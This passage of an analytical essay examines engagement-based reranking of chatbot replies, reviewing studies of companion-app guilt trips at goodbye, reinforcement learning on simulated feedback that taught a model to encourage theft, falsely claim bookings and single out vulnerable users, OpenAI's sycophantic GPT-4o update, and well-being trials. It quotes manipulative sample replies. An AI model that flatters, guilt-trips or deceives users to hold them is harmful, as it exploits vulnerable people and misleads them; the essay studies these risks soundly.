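Scoring replies by predicted joy has a similar problem. A user whose father has just died is unlikely to write a joyful message whatever the chatbot says, but changing the subject might make one slightly more likely. Pang and colleagues warn that reducing controversial replies could discourage talk about serious matters such as social injustice or an upsetting day. The joy scorer's lower rate of controversial replies may be partly due to avoiding such subjects.

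Adding the signals together might not cancel their biases. A reply that ends the conversation scores low on continuation, and a blunt question may score low on hearts. The highest total could go to a reply that flatters the user and then asks a question, such as "You're so patient with her. What did she say?" No published test has examined the replies that a summed score selects.

Explicit ratings also introduce distortions. Beauchamp told Latent Space that users find swearing funny, and that he could make any language model "20% funnier" by training it to swear, though the figure sounds like an off-the-cuff estimate. He gave this as an example of a superficial improvement that raises ratings, and also said that users love compliments from the AI. Swear words and compliments are easy for a model to produce, so a scorer trained on ratings could easily learn to reward them.

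The retry label is harder to judge because nobody has published an inspection of the replies it selects, although reranking with it retained more of Chai's users than reranking with the continuation label. A scorer trained on retries should avoid incoherent replies and replies that break character. But if users mostly retry at turning points in a story, as MiniMax found, the scorer will also learn to favour what they wanted at those moments. In a romantic role-play, it may select a declaration of love before the user has to retry.

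## Can it lead to manipulation?

A question, a joke or a kind word can keep someone talking without manipulating them. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists guilt trips, nagging, exaggeration and threats to sulk as typical examples of manipulation. Philosophers disagree about what these have in common. Some argue that manipulation must be hidden from its target, though people usually notice nagging. Others describe it as trickery that leads a person into a false belief or an emotion that doesn't suit the situation, such as guilt over nothing. A third group describes it as pressure that makes refusing unpleasant but not impossible.

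A reply is manipulative if it influences the user through trickery or pressure. This test is workable, and it covers the usual examples. Suppose a user says goodnight after the quarrel with a sister. "Sleep well" is kind, and the sympathy fits the situation. "What did she say to you?" expresses interest, and the user can easily ignore it. "So you're leaving me alone too?" is manipulative because it makes the user feel guilty for going to bed. "I have something to tell you first" is harder to classify, but it is a trick if the chatbot has nothing worth hearing. An appeal to emotion isn't enough by itself to make a reply manipulative. According to the encyclopedia, graphic warnings about smoking don't seem manipulative. One reason may be that fear is a fitting response to the danger.

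People who manipulate usually mean to, but it is less clear what intent would mean for a system that ranks drafts. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) separates incentive from intent. A system has an incentive to influence people if influencing them would raise its reward in training. It has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves an objective. One definition of intent in the paper requires, roughly, that the system had alternatives, foresaw the result of its choice and benefited from that result. A reranker arguably meets this definition for the user's next message, because it predicts that message for every draft. But it doesn't predict whether a draft will cause guilt or false hope, so under this definition it can't intend to cause them.

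The philosopher Michael Klenk, whose view the encyclopedia describes, doesn't think manipulation requires intent. He treats it as a kind of negligence, in which someone influences another person without caring whether the method shows them any reasons. A company that ranks replies by predicted engagement and never checks how the winning replies work would fit that description. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests attributing intent to an AI system based on its designers' aims, the product's purpose or its foreseeable effects. Intent matters for deciding whom to blame, but a guilt trip puts the same pressure on the user whether or not anyone planned it.

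### Do manipulative replies hold people?

An engagement score will favour manipulative replies only if they resemble replies that users engaged with. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what happens when a user says goodbye. They began with logs from three chatbots, in which 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations contained a farewell.

The team then audited six companion apps. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, played the user for four exchanges, and then the team sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". Two researchers classified 200 replies from each app.

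| App | Share of replies to a goodbye that were manipulative |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

About a third of the manipulative replies suggested the user was leaving too soon. In others, the chatbot claimed it would suffer, pressed for an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, or acted out holding the user back. Flourish, the exception, is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation.

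The audit can't show what produced these replies. De Freitas and colleagues mention optimisation of the model, developers' instructions and side effects of fine-tuning as possible causes. Chai, which has described reranking its replies by engagement, had the lowest rate of such replies among the five apps that sent any. This is weak evidence about reranking, because the apps use different models and characters, and nobody outside the other companies knows how they choose replies. The team also started its Chai conversations through a programming interface, which may not rank replies as the app does.

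The team tested the effect of such replies by having 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4. The software then prompted them to say goodbye, and the chatbot answered with one of six fixed messages. Participants could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange with a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

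| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain goodbye (worded differently in the two experiments) | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| "You're just going to leave?" | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
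| Grabs the user's arm and forbids leaving | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer than a plain goodbye did. The paper's headline figure is a 14-fold increase in messages, though the increase appears to be nearly 16-fold based on the averages in the table. The multiples are large mainly because people who got a plain goodbye sent almost no further messages. In absolute terms, the most effective reply kept people for an extra 82 seconds.

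Enjoyment doesn't seem to explain why people stayed. In the team's statistical analysis, the promise of "one more thing" worked through curiosity, and anger accounted for some of the extra messages after every manipulative reply. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had written again. In about three-quarters of them, people repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they answered politely. One person asked the chatbot, "Are you threatening me?" In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the promise of one more thing raised curiosity but not enjoyment, and it worked as well after five minutes as after 15.

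The study's design probably exaggerates how much of the effect comes from manipulation. The plain goodbye gave people nothing to answer, and the study did not test a friendly question such as "What are you doing tomorrow?", which might also have kept them talking. Participants said goodbye because the software told them to, so some may have been in no hurry to leave.

A scorer trained to predict further messages from conversations like these would probably rank all five manipulative replies above the plain goodbye. A scorer that could predict retention might learn to rank pleading and grabbing lower, because people said those replies would make them want to quit. It would be less likely to mark down the promise of one more thing, which kept people in the conversation longest and did not raise their intention to quit. But the people who rated that intention had only read about the exchange,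 and users who encounter the tactic every night might come to resent it.

### What did training on simulated users produce?

De Freitas and colleagues wrote the manipulative replies in their experiments themselves, so the results don't show whether an automated system would find such replies on its own. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used reinforcement learning to train the chatbot for the simulated users' approval, rather than reranking its replies by whether users would keep talking.

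The team started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, and put it in four kinds of conversation.

| Setting | The simulated user's situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants support for a harmful habit, such as gambling or theft | Encourage the habit |
| Booking | Wants a ticket or reservation, but the booking tool fails | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
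| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

A second language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The team took the probability $P(k)$ that this model assigned to each rating $k$ and calculated the average:

$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{10} k\,P(k)$$

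Conversations in the top sixteenth counted as having received a thumbs-up, and those in the bottom sixteenth a thumbs-down. Training then made replies like those in the top group more probable and replies like those in the bottom group less probable. The updated model held new conversations, and the process repeated.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In one example, a pharmacist with a gambling problem is thinking of selling medication taken from work to buy lottery tickets. The trained model calls the plan clever, explains how to keep anyone from noticing, and adds, "You're not stealing, you're just borrowing against your future winnings." Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful after this training.

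In these first experiments, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. The team then made the therapy setting more realistic by dividing the users into two groups. Vulnerable users gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged their harmful habits, and the rest gave high ratings for sound advice. The chatbot also received notes that described vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on it and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in those users while advising the others appropriately.

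Such a small group can have this much influence because the training uses only the highest- and lowest-rated conversations. At the paper's usual settings, each round draws 160 conversations per environment, and the ten with the highest ratings count as thumbs-up examples. About three of the 160 would involve vulnerable users. If encouraging those users earns the highest ratings, their conversations make up about three of the ten thumbs-up examples.

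The model could also identify vulnerable users without a note about their gullibility. In follow-up tests where half the users were vulnerable, it learned to tell the two groups apart by favourite colour when that was the only difference in the notes. When both groups opened with identical messages, it had to infer who was vulnerable from the rest of the conversation and made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others.

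Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they mixed examples from publicly available safety datasets into the training data. Even when these examples made up three-quarters of the data, harmful behaviour fell little. The models did score better on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, so a company that relied on those tests could have concluded that the remedy had worked. Without a remedy, the model trained on a group of users of whom 2% were vulnerable scored about the same on these tests as the original model.

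The other remedy was to use GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as a judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting it led the model to stop falsely claiming that it had bought tickets and instead steer users away from booking, which the judge often missed. In the therapy setting, the judge removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

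The experiments can't show how common this would be with real people, because the team wrote the users' weaknesses into the simulation. In the advice setting, users who make the harmful choice always have a good experience, so they may rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The team calls this setup unrealistic but argues that the results matter as long as a small minority of real users reward harmful replies in some situations. That seems likely for flattery and agreement, but less certain for encouragement to steal. The team also trained the model on conversations of only one or two turns, because training on conversations of up to ten turns was unstable.

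### What happened with GPT-4o?

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that it had trained partly on users' reactions. The update flattered users and, by OpenAI's account, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that it had added a reward signal to its reinforcement learning, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In some cases, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations made the effects worse. An earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

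The tests before release mostly looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and chose to launch. The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the model's earlier version on Monday.

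OpenAI says its A/B tests measure "usage patterns", among other things, but it doesn't give the results. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report for The New York Times that OpenAI's engineers created many versions of the update and used tests of intelligence and safety to narrow them down to a handful. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred the replies of a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users. After the failed launch, OpenAI went back to a version from late March called GG, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic.

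In this episode, OpenAI trained a model partly on users' ratings, then used users' behaviour to help choose which version to release, rather than reranking replies live. That choice resembles best-of-N with whole models in place of drafts. It relied on what users did, so a scorer's bad predictions can't explain the result. People in the test came back more often to HH, a version that flattered them, but flattery may not be the reason, because HH differed from the other versions in several ways.

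Empty flattery can count as manipulation by trickery, even when nobody plans it. When a user mockingly asked about opening a café that served soggy cereal, the chatbot replied that the idea "has potential". Someone asking seriously might have believed it. OpenAI says the behaviour was unintended, but its staff had raised the concern before launch, so the episode fits Klenk's idea of negligence better than intentional manipulation.

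OpenAI remained under pressure to keep people coming back. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, some users protested. The company said that 0.1% of users still used it every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated could be about 100,000 people.

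### Could reranking do this without training?

A reranker can send a manipulative reply only if the chatbot drafts one and the scorer ranks it first. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues kept the conversations that users rated best and trained the next model to imitate them. This produced similar manipulative behaviour to their main method, but more slowly and less reliably. Selection by users' ratings can therefore push a model towards manipulation, but each round of training in those experiments also changed what the model wrote next, which live reranking does not do.

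Best-of-N can make a reply at most N times as likely, so reranking a handful of drafts could not make a safety-trained model that seldom encourages gamblers do so routinely. A reranker that predicts only the next message also chooses one reply at a time, so it can't build up to a later request over several turns. The risk is greater on a companion app where guilt trips are already common among the drafts.

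Reranking could, however, single out vulnerable users, because the scorer takes the conversation into account and can rank the same drafts differently for different people. In an invented example, 5% of the drafts for each user encourage a harmful habit. The scorer ranks them first for the 2% of users who respond well to them and last for everyone else. The table shows how often each group would receive an encouraging reply if all users send the same number of messages.

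| Drafts | Vulnerable users | Other users | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 19% | almost never | 0.4% |
| 16 | 56% | almost never | 1.1% |

Reranking 16 drafts reduces the overall rate of harmful replies by more than three-quarters, but vulnerable users receive them 11 times as often as before. A company that monitored only the overall rate would conclude that reranking had made its chatbot safer.

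A real scorer would separate the two groups less cleanly. It might have enough data to learn the difference, since one of Chai's scorers was trained on 12 million logged replies, and 2% of those is 240,000. But that scorer reads only the last 256 tokens, so the signs of vulnerability would have to appear in recent messages. In one of Williams and colleagues' tests, where the user's opening message gave few clues to vulnerability, the model struggled to tell the groups apart in one-turn conversations but had no trouble with two turns. None of the published work on engagement scorers described so far tests whether they distinguish the two groups.

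Language models learn from human writing, which contains plenty of manipulation, so some of their drafts are likely to be manipulative too. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan et al., 2026) tested 13 models in 1,000 invented situations, including emotional support, shopping and life planning. An instruction hidden from the user set each model's main objective. GPT-4o played the user for four turns, and another copy of GPT-4o scored the conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulative tactics, for a possible total of 150.

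Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek V3.2 averaged more than 30 points for manipulation, and the other nine models scored lower. These four are among the more capable models tested, but so is GPT-5.4, which was in the lower group. A capable model therefore isn't necessarily highly manipulative. Sycophantic feedback was one of the three most common tactics, averaging more than 3 points out of 10. In conversations about emotional support, the models used sycophantic feedback and making the user dependent more than other tactics. No model flatly denied facts in any of the 13,000 conversations.

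These scores are better evidence of what models will do when given a goal than of how they ordinarily behave. DeepSeek V3.2's tactics changed considerably when the researchers gave it more benign or more malicious instructions. The judge also read the models' private reasoning, so a model could gain points for a thought the user never saw. GPT-4o, which simulated the user, resisted less in conversations with more emotional blackmail or encouragement of dependence, but this is not evidence of how people would respond.

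The finding most relevant to reranking is that widely used models flatter users and encourage dependence under some instructions. Companion apps also give their models hidden instructions, such as to play a jealous partner, which could make manipulative drafts more common before any scorer ranks them. A company could measure the scorer's effect by sending its chatbot the same goodbyes with the reward model on and then off, and counting the manipulative replies each time. Neither Chai nor any other company discussed here has published such a comparison.

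## Are users worse off?

Nobody has to keep talking to a chatbot, so continued use is some evidence that people value it. An app that bores or annoys its users loses them. In Chai's 30-day test, the scorer trained to avoid replies that users rejected kept more people than the one trained to prolong conversations, which is roughly what we would expect if people stay because they are satisfied.

A company also has to find out what users like, and engagement signals at least come from the users themselves. The main alternative is to ask paid annotators, but an annotator judging a stranger's role-play didn't choose the character and doesn't know what happened in the story last week. Annotators' tastes also differ even when they follow the same guidelines, which may be one reason Meta's preference models were poor at predicting a single annotator's choice.

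Experiments also suggest that companion chatbots can help. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) measured people's loneliness before and after they talked to a companion. A single session reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person did, and more than watching YouTube videos. Another experiment found reductions over a week. Feeling heard explained more of the benefit than the chatbot's skill at conversation. Participants also underestimated how much a companion would help, so some people who would benefit may never try one.

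The human partner in that comparison was a stranger, which made it an easy test for the chatbot. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an experiment with a result less favourable to chatbots: texting an AI companion every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly assigned human peer. The comparison wasn't quite even, because the human pairs had met briefly beforehand and it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

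Both experiments compare a chatbot with some other way to spend the time. Judging engagement reranking requires comparing how users fare with replies picked to hold them and with the same chatbot's ordinary replies. A lonely person could be better off with a companion chatbot than without one, but better off still with one whose replies aren't chosen to prolong the conversation.

### What people do and what they endorse

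Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from people's choices, from stated preferences, which people report when asked. The continuation label relies on revealed preference, because a reply counts as wanted if the user answered it. In the quarrel example, a user who answers "What did she say to you?" at midnight reveals a preference for talking over sleeping, but might say the next morning that going to bed would have been better.

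How an experience feels at the time can differ from how the person judges it. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe someone who enjoys scrolling and snacking while knowing that it isn't good for them, and an athlete who suffers through a workout and is proud of it afterwards. A scorer that learns only from the next message can overrate experiences like the scrolling and underrate those like the workout.

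Choices also depend on what else is available. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, conducted as part of a six-month study. The interviewees valued being able to talk at any time without being judged. But several couldn't afford therapy, and some kept using the chatbot although they worried about dependence or one-sided validation. One said, "I actually do wish I had somebody to talk this through". Such people's behaviour shows that they prefer the chatbot to their alternatives, but not that they would prefer a version that is harder to leave.

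Stated preferences have their own faults. People misremember, give answers that sound respectable, and can't report effects they haven't noticed. They may also sincerely prefer something that harms them. Researchers therefore have to measure well-being separately, usually with questionnaires about loneliness, mood and relationships.

### Heavy use and loneliness

In the best-known trial of this kind, researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu et al., 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, neutral voice or more emotionally engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen).

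People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the team adjusted for where they started on each measure. But the team didn't assign people's daily usage, so heavy use may not have caused these outcomes. Someone having a bad month may both talk to a chatbot more and end the month lonelier. Across all participants, loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly. No group went without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain those changes.

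The randomised comparison looks more favourable to engaging design. People used the engaging voice for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text. After adjustment for time spent, people using the engaging voice were slightly less lonely than those using text (a coefficient of −0.03, on a scale from 1 to 4) and less dependent on the chatbot (−0.11, on a scale from 1 to 5). These advantages faded with longer daily use.

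The published comparison adjusts for time spent, but the engaging voice itself increased that time. If longer use is harmful, the adjustment leaves out the harm the voice caused by increasing use. The comparison therefore can't show whether the version people used longest left them better or worse off overall.

Later studies without random assignment have a similar difficulty. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found no direct link between how intensively people used a companion at the start and their later well-being, but it did find a small negative indirect link through continued use. That link may exist because people who are doing badly are more likely to keep using a companion.

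*Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026) reports on Ash, a chatbot designed for mental health. Users' sleep, relationships and life satisfaction improved over four weeks, but the total number of messages they sent predicted none of these improvements. The paper suggests that encouraging people to return regularly may do more good than lengthening conversations. If so, retention would be a better target than conversation length, at least for a chatbot built to help. But users who feel better may be more willing to come back, and some would have improved without the app.

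### Wanting more and liking less

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, directly varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with the user. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, they randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to different versions. The more relationship-seeking versions joked, expressed feelings, claimed experiences of their own and showed a personal interest in the user. Participants had a five- to ten-minute conversation every weekday for four weeks.

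All the versions came from one model, Llama-3.1-70B. The team trained a steering vector, which is a direction in the model's activations (the numbers it computes while writing) that corresponds to relationship-seeking. They then added a multiple of it as the model wrote:

$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

Here $h$ stands for the original activations, $v$ for the steering vector and $\lambda$ for its strength. At $\lambda=0$ the model behaves as usual. Positive values make it warmer and more personal, and negative values make it colder and more formal. The trial used five values of $\lambda$ between −1 and 1.

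The team distinguished liking (how pleasant people find the chatbot) from wanting (the desire to keep using it). Psychologists make the same distinction when they study addiction, where people can crave something they no longer enjoy. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 points out of 100 |
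| How likeable it was | +5.4 points |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 points (could be chance) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Mood straight after a conversation | +2.5 points |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations (−0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 standard deviations (−0.02 to 0.10) |

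People rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Sadness at the end of conversations grew, mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access. Ratings from a first encounter therefore overstate how much people will like such a chatbot a month later. Chai's three-hour rating tests could have the same problem.

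About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. The team estimates that one more person develops this pattern for every 23 given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. They call it a signal of dependency, but being sad that a daily conversation is ending is much milder than clinical addiction. A larger group, 45%, came to both like and want the chatbot more.

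Moderate relationship-seeking, at $\lambda=0.5$, produced the most engagement and attachment, while the strongest version put people off. A scorer that learned from users' reactions would probably settle near that middle level, where the chatbot just seems friendly. The team estimates that the median model released in 2025 was already at about $\lambda=0.28$.

The results for emotional and social health are evidence against large effects in either direction. The confidence interval for emotional health is narrow enough to make a large average harm or benefit from the warmer manner unlikely. People who discussed emotional matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The team suspects a missed opportunity rather than direct harm, because the emotional group did no worse than a separate set of people who had only one conversation,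 though that comparison wasn't randomised.

The trial fixed how often and roughly how long people talked, which is an important limit on what it can show about reranking. If an engaging chatbot harms people by taking up time they would have spent asleep or with friends, a trial with a schedule of ten minutes a day would miss most of that harm.

An AI system designed to improve well-being may do somewhat better. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial among students, found that an AI programme improved some positive feelings relative to a control group but had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety or anger.

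### What flattery does to judgement

Sycophancy can affect how people treat others without making them feel worse. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people had an eight-turn conversation with a version of GPT-4o about a real conflict from their own lives.

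In the live conversations, people who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were 0.49 points less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. They trusted the chatbot more and rated themselves about 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. The effects on judgement were larger in the imagined disputes, where people had less at stake and less knowledge of their own to check the reply against.

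The comparison exaggerates the effect of flattery alone. The instructions, given in the paper's 2025 preprint, told one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. The second version therefore criticized users, and some of the gap may come from criticism making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and say that people often took neutral replies as approval.

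In a follow-up, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), two of whom also worked on the earlier experiments, compared a sycophantic chatbot with one that presented several perspectives without taking sides. In an experiment with 1,099 people, those who had a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who talked to the neutral one. The questions differed from those in the earlier experiments, so this result doesn't refute the earlier findings. But it suggests that disapproval accounted for part of the original effect.

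In the main trial, 1,364 Americans used a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal problems over three weeks. Users of the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among users of the neutral version. They spent no less time with other people, and their general mood was no different. They were nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for advice as to ask friends and family.

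Ibrahim and colleagues think the chatbot raised the standard by which people judged their friends. Participants in the neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by people than by the chatbot. In the sycophantic group the difference was only 0.13 points, and this smaller difference statistically accounted for 41% of the drop in satisfaction. But the drop is small, and the team had registered the measure as exploratory. They also chose topics on which agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so everyday conversations might have less effect.

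In another of their experiments, 500 people tried all three versions, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice. People's stated preference and the engagement signal both favoured the chatbot that left people less satisfied with their social lives. Asking users straight after a chat which version they preferred would therefore not have exposed the problem. Similarly, the small group who tried OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update before launch seemed to like it.

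An affirming reply can still be what a user needs. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) analysed Reddit discussions of ChatGPT and found that people dealing with trauma, illness or isolation often sought affirming replies and described them as supportive. Others in the same discussions compared their need for validation to an addiction. We can't tell from these posts who was helped, but they are a reason not to count every comforting reply as a harm.

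Models also seem to criticise people less when they are struggling. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, gave seven models accounts of people's behaviour, first as a story about someone else and then as the user's own. The models left out between 28% and 46% of their critical judgements when they addressed the user directly. Most left out more when given information about the user's mood, especially if the user was lonely or distressed. The study measured replies and not their effects, but it suggests that draft replies to a lonely user contain less criticism even before a reranker chooses among them.

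### A comparison from Twitter

Social media researchers have directly compared what an engagement ranking shows people with what those people say they want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a February 2023 study of 806 Twitter users. For each user, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

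The tweets picked by Twitter's ranking expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24), and they made readers feel worse about their political opponents (by 0.17). Readers also reported more happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety, so the ranking seems to have favoured strong emotion in general. But readers did not prefer the political tweets it selected, even though Twitter's own experiments had shown that users spend more time on the ranked feed.

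The team also worked out what each person would have seen if Twitter had ranked the same tweets by stated preference. Those feeds had less anger and hostility, but possibly more content that agreed with the reader's views. In the sycophancy results, people also said they wanted the version that agreed with them.

Twitter's ranking used a signal similar to Chai's. It predicted replies, among other things, and an indignant reply counted as engagement, just as it does under Chai's continuation label. Both systems learn from what people do within seconds or minutes, when a provocation is most effective.

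The comparison with Twitter is weaker for content. Twitter can choose among posts by many people, some of whom write to provoke, while a reranker has a handful of drafts from one model that may have had safety training. Hostility towards political opponents is therefore less likely to dominate. Flattery and attachment are more of a concern, because a chatbot addresses one person and can refer to that person's life. The baselines also differ. A chronological feed doesn't use predicted engagement, but a randomly chosen draft may come from a model already trained to please people.

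### The trial nobody seems to have run

No published trial appears to have compared the same chatbot with and without an engagement ranker and measured whether users were better or worse off. Irvine and colleagues made that comparison in a 30-day test but didn't measure well-being. The trials of well-being and sycophancy varied voice, manner or instructions rather than the ranking of replies. Their results apply to reranking only if a ranker would select similar replies often enough to matter.

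Such a trial would be cheap for a company that already runs A/B tests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations between two equal groups, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about

$$n = \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

people in each group. An effect of 0.2 standard deviations, like the drop in social satisfaction, requires about 390 people per group, and one of 0.05 requires about 6,300. Even the larger number is a tiny fraction of the people who use Chai's app.

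Surveying the right people is harder. Reranking can change which users stay, so surveying only those who remain could mislead. The researchers would have to follow up with everyone they had assigned to a group, including people who deleted the app in the first week.

A trial would need to be much larger to detect harm confined to a small share of users. Suppose reranking lowers the well-being of 2% of users by half a standard deviation and leaves everyone else unaffected. Average well-being would fall by 0.01 standard deviations, and detecting that would take about 157,000 people in each trial group. If the researchers could identify the vulnerable users beforehand and test them separately, about 63 in each group would be enough.

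## What could replies be ranked by instead?

A reranker can use any scorer that assigns a number to a draft. A company could keep drafting several replies but change what the scorer predicts, add other scores, rely on the score less, or let users decide what it rewards. None of the published live tests described here compares an engagement ranker with one built around users' interests. Most of the evidence on alternatives comes from training experiments, simulations and tests of existing models.

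### A different signal

The easiest change is to the label, because the logs already contain the data. Ranking by Chai's combined label, which requires that the user continues and doesn't ask for a different reply, kept more users than ranking by continuation alone. Ranking by the joy label that Pang and colleagues tried led to controversial replies being chosen much less often. But both labels depend on the user's next few messages. Someone who is told that a quarrel was all their sister's fault may answer joyfully, keep talking and never ask for another version, so the reply that blamed her would count as a success under either label.

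Pang and colleagues suggest releasing the improved chatbot, collecting new reactions and retraining, so that users' responses can correct a habit such as asking too many questions. This works only for habits that users react badly to, and users who enjoy flattery will keep rewarding it in each round.

A company could also ask users to rate how helpful replies are instead of how engaging they are. Participants in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging but no more helpful, and their helpfulness ratings changed little over the month. A scorer trained on helpfulness ratings would therefore probably do less to make a chatbot act like a friend than one trained on engagement ratings. But it would be harder to use for role-play, where the user often has no task, and it would reward bad advice that sounds good until the user acts on it.

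### Several scores together

A second score can represent what engagement leaves out. Let $E$, $H$ and $S$ be a draft's predicted engagement, helpfulness and safety. The simplest combination is a weighted sum:

$$\text{score}(r) = w_E\,E(r) + w_H\,H(r) + w_S\,S(r)$$

The alternative is a constraint. The system discards every draft that falls below a floor for helpfulness ($h$) or safety ($s$) and sends the most engaging of the rest:

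$$\max_r\; E(r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad H(r) \ge h,\;\; S(r) \ge s$$

The difference shows in the three drafts for the user who is going to bed after a quarrel with a sister. The helpfulness and safety scores, like the engagement scores, are invented.

| Candidate reply | Engagement | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good night | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| "What did she say to you?" | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
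| Condemning the sister | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

| Rule | Reply sent |
|---|---|
| Engagement alone | The question |
| Sum with equal weights of 1 | The question, by 2.25 to 2.20 |
| Sum with helpfulness counted twice | Good night, by 3.10 to 2.75 |
| Floors of 0.4 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety | The question |
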